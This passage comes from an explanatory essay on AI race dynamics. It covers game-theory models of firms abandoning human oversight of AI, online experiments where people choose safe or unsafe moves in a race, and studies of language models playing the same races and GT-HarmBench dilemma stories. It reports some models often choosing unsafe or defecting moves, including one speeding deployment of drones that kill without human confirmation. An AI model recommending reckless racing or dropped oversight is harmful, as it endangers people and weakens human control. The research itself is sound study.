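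Race models also treat a firm as one player that sets its own level of safety. In Huang and colleagues' model, employees decide how to use AI, and small differences between them can have large effects. With the paper's usual values, a fast worker whose checking ability is 0.35 does every task by hand. At 0.36, the worker delegates every task, catches about 35% of the AI's errors, and succeeds slightly less often than when working by hand. Most of a firm's work could move to AI without its managers changing any rules.

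Firms also choose their level of oversight again and again. The two software firms could sustain oversight if each round had at least a 40% chance of leading to another, but that calculation was about keeping oversight that they already had. Suppose both have dropped it, and restoring it costs each firm *F* while its staff relearn the work. If both threaten to drop oversight again should the other fail to restore it, a joint return is an equilibrium only when the chance of another round is at least:

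(T − R + *F*)/(T − P + *F*)

With the original payoffs and *F* = 20, this is 22/25, or 88%. Firms with a 60% chance of another round could therefore keep oversight indefinitely, but can't restore it once they lose it. This is a strong argument for acting before firms drop oversight, and for paying some staff to keep doing the work by hand even when AI does it better.

Choices about oversight often involve no single prize, so a software firm that falls slightly behind has less reason to gamble than a developer trailing in a race to superintelligence. But a firm that saves money by skipping approvals wants to skip them even without rivals. In the layoff model, a monopolist still automates 20% of its tasks. It would automate the same share if all the damage fell on outsiders and fines added as little as 0.4 to its cost per task.

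The remedies also differ. A windfall clause made teams in the precipice model more careful, but a tax on profits has no effect in the layoff model because it shrinks the gains and losses from automation by the same proportion. A charge on each automated task does reduce automation. The equivalent for oversight would be a charge on each consequential action that nobody checked. To collect it, a regulator would need records that show whether someone actually checked an action or just clicked to approve it.

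## How do people and AI models play these races in experiments?

For years, the main evidence about how people behave in AI races came from role-play. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the tabletop game Intelligence Rising from 2020 to 2024. Players represent the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, trying to build AI that would transform the world. The companies usually stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and deception was common even after they were made. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

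These are the recollections of three facilitators, and the game exists partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks. The recollections are a good source of hypotheses, but they aren't measurements. The controlled experiments use a much simpler game.

### How unsafe play spreads

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts introduced this game in *To regulate or not*. Two developers must complete the same number of steps, and the first to finish wins a prize. In each round, a developer plays safe or unsafe. Safe play costs money and moves at speed 1, while unsafe play is free and moves at a higher speed *s*. Each round also brings in income, which the developers split in proportion to their speeds. Unsafe play can lead to a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned. The probability of a setback is *p* for a developer that always plays unsafe and half of *p* for one that does so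 half the time.

The players belong to a large population and imitate each other instead of working out their best responses. From time to time, one player compares its payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy. If the other player earns *x* more, the probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−β*x*)), where β measures how strongly payoffs guide imitation. At β = 0.1, a player has a 73% chance of copying someone who earns 10 more.

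Suppose the prize is so large that the income and costs of each step hardly matter. Let 1 be what each of two safe developers earns per step by sharing the prize. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast, so each earns *s*(1 − *p*). An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 2*s*(1 − *p*), and the safe one gets nothing. At *s* = 1.5, the payoffs are:

| Setback risk | T | R | P | S | Game | What spreads |
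|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | Deadlock | unsafe play |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | unsafe play |
| 70% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | Assurance game | unsafe play |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | Assurance game | safe play |

Both developers earn more if both play safe than if both play unsafe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% here. But in a population that is half safe and half unsafe, a safe developer earns 0.5 on average and an unsafe one earns 1.5*s*(1 − *p*), so safe play tends to win out only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe play tends to take over even though everyone would earn more if nobody used it. The game is an assurance game from 67%, but unsafe play remains risk-dominant up to 78%.

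With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94% and the lower one stays at 33%. One unsafe developer is enough to beat all the others, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

Han and his co-authors conclude that regulation would do harm below 33%, because unsafe play gets everyone to the prize sooner. I don't think this tells a regulator much, since their measure of welfare includes only the developers' payoffs. They also tested a setback that wipes out the rival's earnings too, and found the same thresholds, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. Two firms that depend on the same payment network have a whole business to lose, so the thresholds would not apply to them.

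The advice changes if the prize is so distant that developers care mainly about the income from each step. Suppose they share an income of 4, safe play costs 1 and nobody monitors them. Developers that start safe and then copy their rival tend to displace unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 25%, but unsafe play gives everyone a higher payoff until the risk reaches 50%. Between 25% and 50%, developers in the model are therefore too careful, again judged only by their own payoffs.

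*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed the players on networks that determined who competed with whom. Unsafe play was much rarer when a few developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few. When every developer had the same number of rivals, the network had almost no effect on unsafe play.

### People in the race

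*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, describes how people played a version of this game online. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Each received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. Participants played in pairs. Each player ran a company and could see the other's previous move and position.

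A safe move advanced a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won £2, or the two shared it if they were level. Each round also paid a few pence, with more for unsafe moves. The winner, but not the loser, could then lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was proportional to the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

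Participants played unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task also did not predict unsafe play. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its higher rate is hard to interpret because 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for nationality and other traits.

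The maximum risk mattered surprisingly little, given that it changes the game. The next table shows the expected payoffs, in units of two pence, if each player must be always safe or always unsafe.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed to play safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | never worthwhile |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Assurance game | 68% |
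| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Assurance game | 3% |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between 13% and 51%, and no group played with a maximum risk in that range. When the maximum risk is 90%, a player should choose safety even if it is almost sure that its opponent won't.

But players could also mix safe and unsafe moves. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a single unsafe move carries a 10% risk. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a player who makes one unsafe move wins the race and gets about 99 on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. If both players make one unsafe move, each gets 54, and a player who stays safe while the other makes one gets 9. So the choice between no unsafe moves and one is a prisoner's dilemma even at the highest risk. In the precipice model, too, small cuts in safety benefited players where large ones did not. This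 may be why a higher maximum risk deterred so few people, although it doesn't explain why they played unsafe more than half the time.

The imitation model fits these data poorly. When payoffs strongly guide imitation, it predicts unsafe play rates of 99%, 98% and 2% in the three groups. It comes closest to the data when β is 200 times smaller and players often switch strategy at random.

The best predictor of a player's move was the opponent's previous move. Suppose a player is level with the opponent, has just played safe, and has a 50% chance of playing unsafe next if the opponent also played safe. If the opponent played unsafe instead, the estimated chance rises to about 65%. People in an assurance game should respond this way, but people also reciprocate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so we can't tell from this result which game the players thought they were playing.

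The effect in the paper's title is weaker. If both players have just played safe, being a full step behind raises a 50% chance of unsafe play to about 57%. This result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. If both have just played unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with the player in front more likely to play unsafe again. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed. The experiment therefore gives weak support to the theory that players gamble when they are behind, and better support to the idea that one company's recklessness provokes another's.

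### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models each play the two-player race against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). The models were recent, but not the strongest available by the end of the year. The table shows how often the models played unsafe in the first five rounds and what best predicted their moves.

| Player | Unsafe moves | Best predictor |
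|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | none reliable |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | risk level |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | none reliable |
| People | 56% | opponent's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | risk level |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | opponent's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | risk level |

Claude Opus 5 had the most extreme policy. It played unsafe on almost every move when the maximum risk was 10% and on almost none when it was 90%. Its average of 33% implies that it mostly played safe at 60% too. Two players who could choose together would agree on the same policy under the table of payoffs for people. At the lowest risk, they would each get 61 by playing unsafe and 59 by playing safe, and at the other two risk levels they would do best by playing safe for 59 each. But Opus was playing against a copy of itself, which is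 an unusually predictable partner, and it might have played differently against a rival that played unsafe.

GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average almost exactly, but its play looked quite different. People responded mainly to their opponent's last move, while the model's moves showed no clear pattern. Pham and colleagues also sorted all the races into eleven common sequences of moves and positions. People's races included all eleven, but two of these sequences covered all of Opus's races and 93% of Sonnet's. Rival firms that took their strategy from the same model would probably make much more similar choices than human managers would.

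Pham and colleagues changed a few words in the prompt, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious. This raised the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points among the models they tested this way. A model's rate of unsafe play therefore depends heavily on its instructions and doesn't measure a fixed attitude to safety.

It's also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoffs 17% of the time. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters, the model's choices depended on which letter stood for which move. Stronger models should be better at the arithmetic, but the labels could still influence their choices,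 as well as people's.

The races with three to five players used only the two small OpenAI models:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

The imitation model predicts that unsafe play spreads more easily in larger groups, but unsafe play doesn't rise steadily with group size in either row. This is a weak test, because each figure comes from 30 races and the payoffs and prompts changed along with the number of players.

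GPT-5-nano played unsafe on 20% of its moves when it was leading and on 33% when it was last, which fits the theory that players who are behind take more risks. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed, with unsafe play on 63% of moves when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal occurs because unsafe moves put a player in front, so the leaders are often the players who were already reckless. The same problem affects the human data, in which winners had played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

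### Giving the models a story

Real decisions about AI don't come with a payoff table, so *GT-HarmBench*, first released in February 2026, tests models on stories instead. GPT-5.1 wrote the 1,535 stories from entries in a database of AI risks. Each story describes two parties with a choice to make and has the structure of one of six standard games. Fifteen models chose for both parties, in a single round with no communication.

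The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of stories. They did so in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas, 57% of the stag hunts (assurance games) and 77% of the games of chicken. Individual models differed widely. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 reached that outcome 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time. In the story about drones that can kill without human confirmation, Opus chose to limit them and Grok chose to speed up deployment.

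A model that cooperated in one game did not necessarily cooperate in another. Gemini 3 Flash reached the best outcome in 18% of prisoner's dilemmas and 85% of stag hunts. This is how a self-interested player who trusts its partner would behave. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, reaching the best outcome in 59% of prisoner's dilemmas and 31% of stag hunts. Incentives don't easily explain this, because cooperating is a best response to cooperation in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

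The models' choices also depended on how the games were presented. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models reached the best joint outcome in prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken about 11 percentage points less often. When they removed the story and left only the numbers, the models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A company that asks an AI model whether to keep human approval could get different advice depending on whether it describes the possible accident in words or provides only numbers.

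The researchers also tried five remedies by describing each one to the models in the prompt. A trusted mediator who recommends an action to each side raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. Contracts described as binding, though nobody enforced them, raised it by only 3. In the game of chicken, contracts and messages made outcomes worse. A model that had heard the other side would give way often pressed on, and the share of stories in which both sides pressed on rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages.

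These scores can't show which game an actual AI race matches, because GPT-5.1 wrote each story to fit a game chosen beforehand. On average, a risk that involved several parties fitted three of the six games.

### Experiments with human oversight

No race experiment yet seems to have let players choose how much human oversight to keep. In the online race, players could press an "unsafe" button to make their company faster, but no AI acted for the company, so they had none to check or stop. A setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in most race models the danger also falls on rivals. Players therefore had no reason to fear a rival's accident, and no temptation to take risks whose harm would fall partly on others. The prize was also only £2, and people may take more risks with that than with a company or a country.

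In the closest experiment, reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants acted as competing firms that could let a self-learning algorithm set their prices. They delegated more when they could override the algorithm. If firms treat AI agents the same way, being able to intervene will reassure managers and lead them to hand over more work. Whether that increases or reduces real oversight depends on how often managers intervene, as it does with approval prompts that users accept almost every time.

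Delegating to artificial agents can make a group safer. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, discusses experiments with a game in which a group must contribute enough money to avoid a probable loss for everyone. Groups succeeded more often when artificial agents played for them. But most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves, perhaps because the agents left some with much less money than others.

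Interviews are closer to everyday oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who work with AI agents said they checked less when time was short, because finishing the task mattered more than understanding how the agent had done it. One said that without AI tools "we will be behind, because others are using AI tools". Another felt that their coding skills were getting rusty. These remarks fit the models of competition and lost skill, but they are self-reports, and the study did not vary what competitors were doing.
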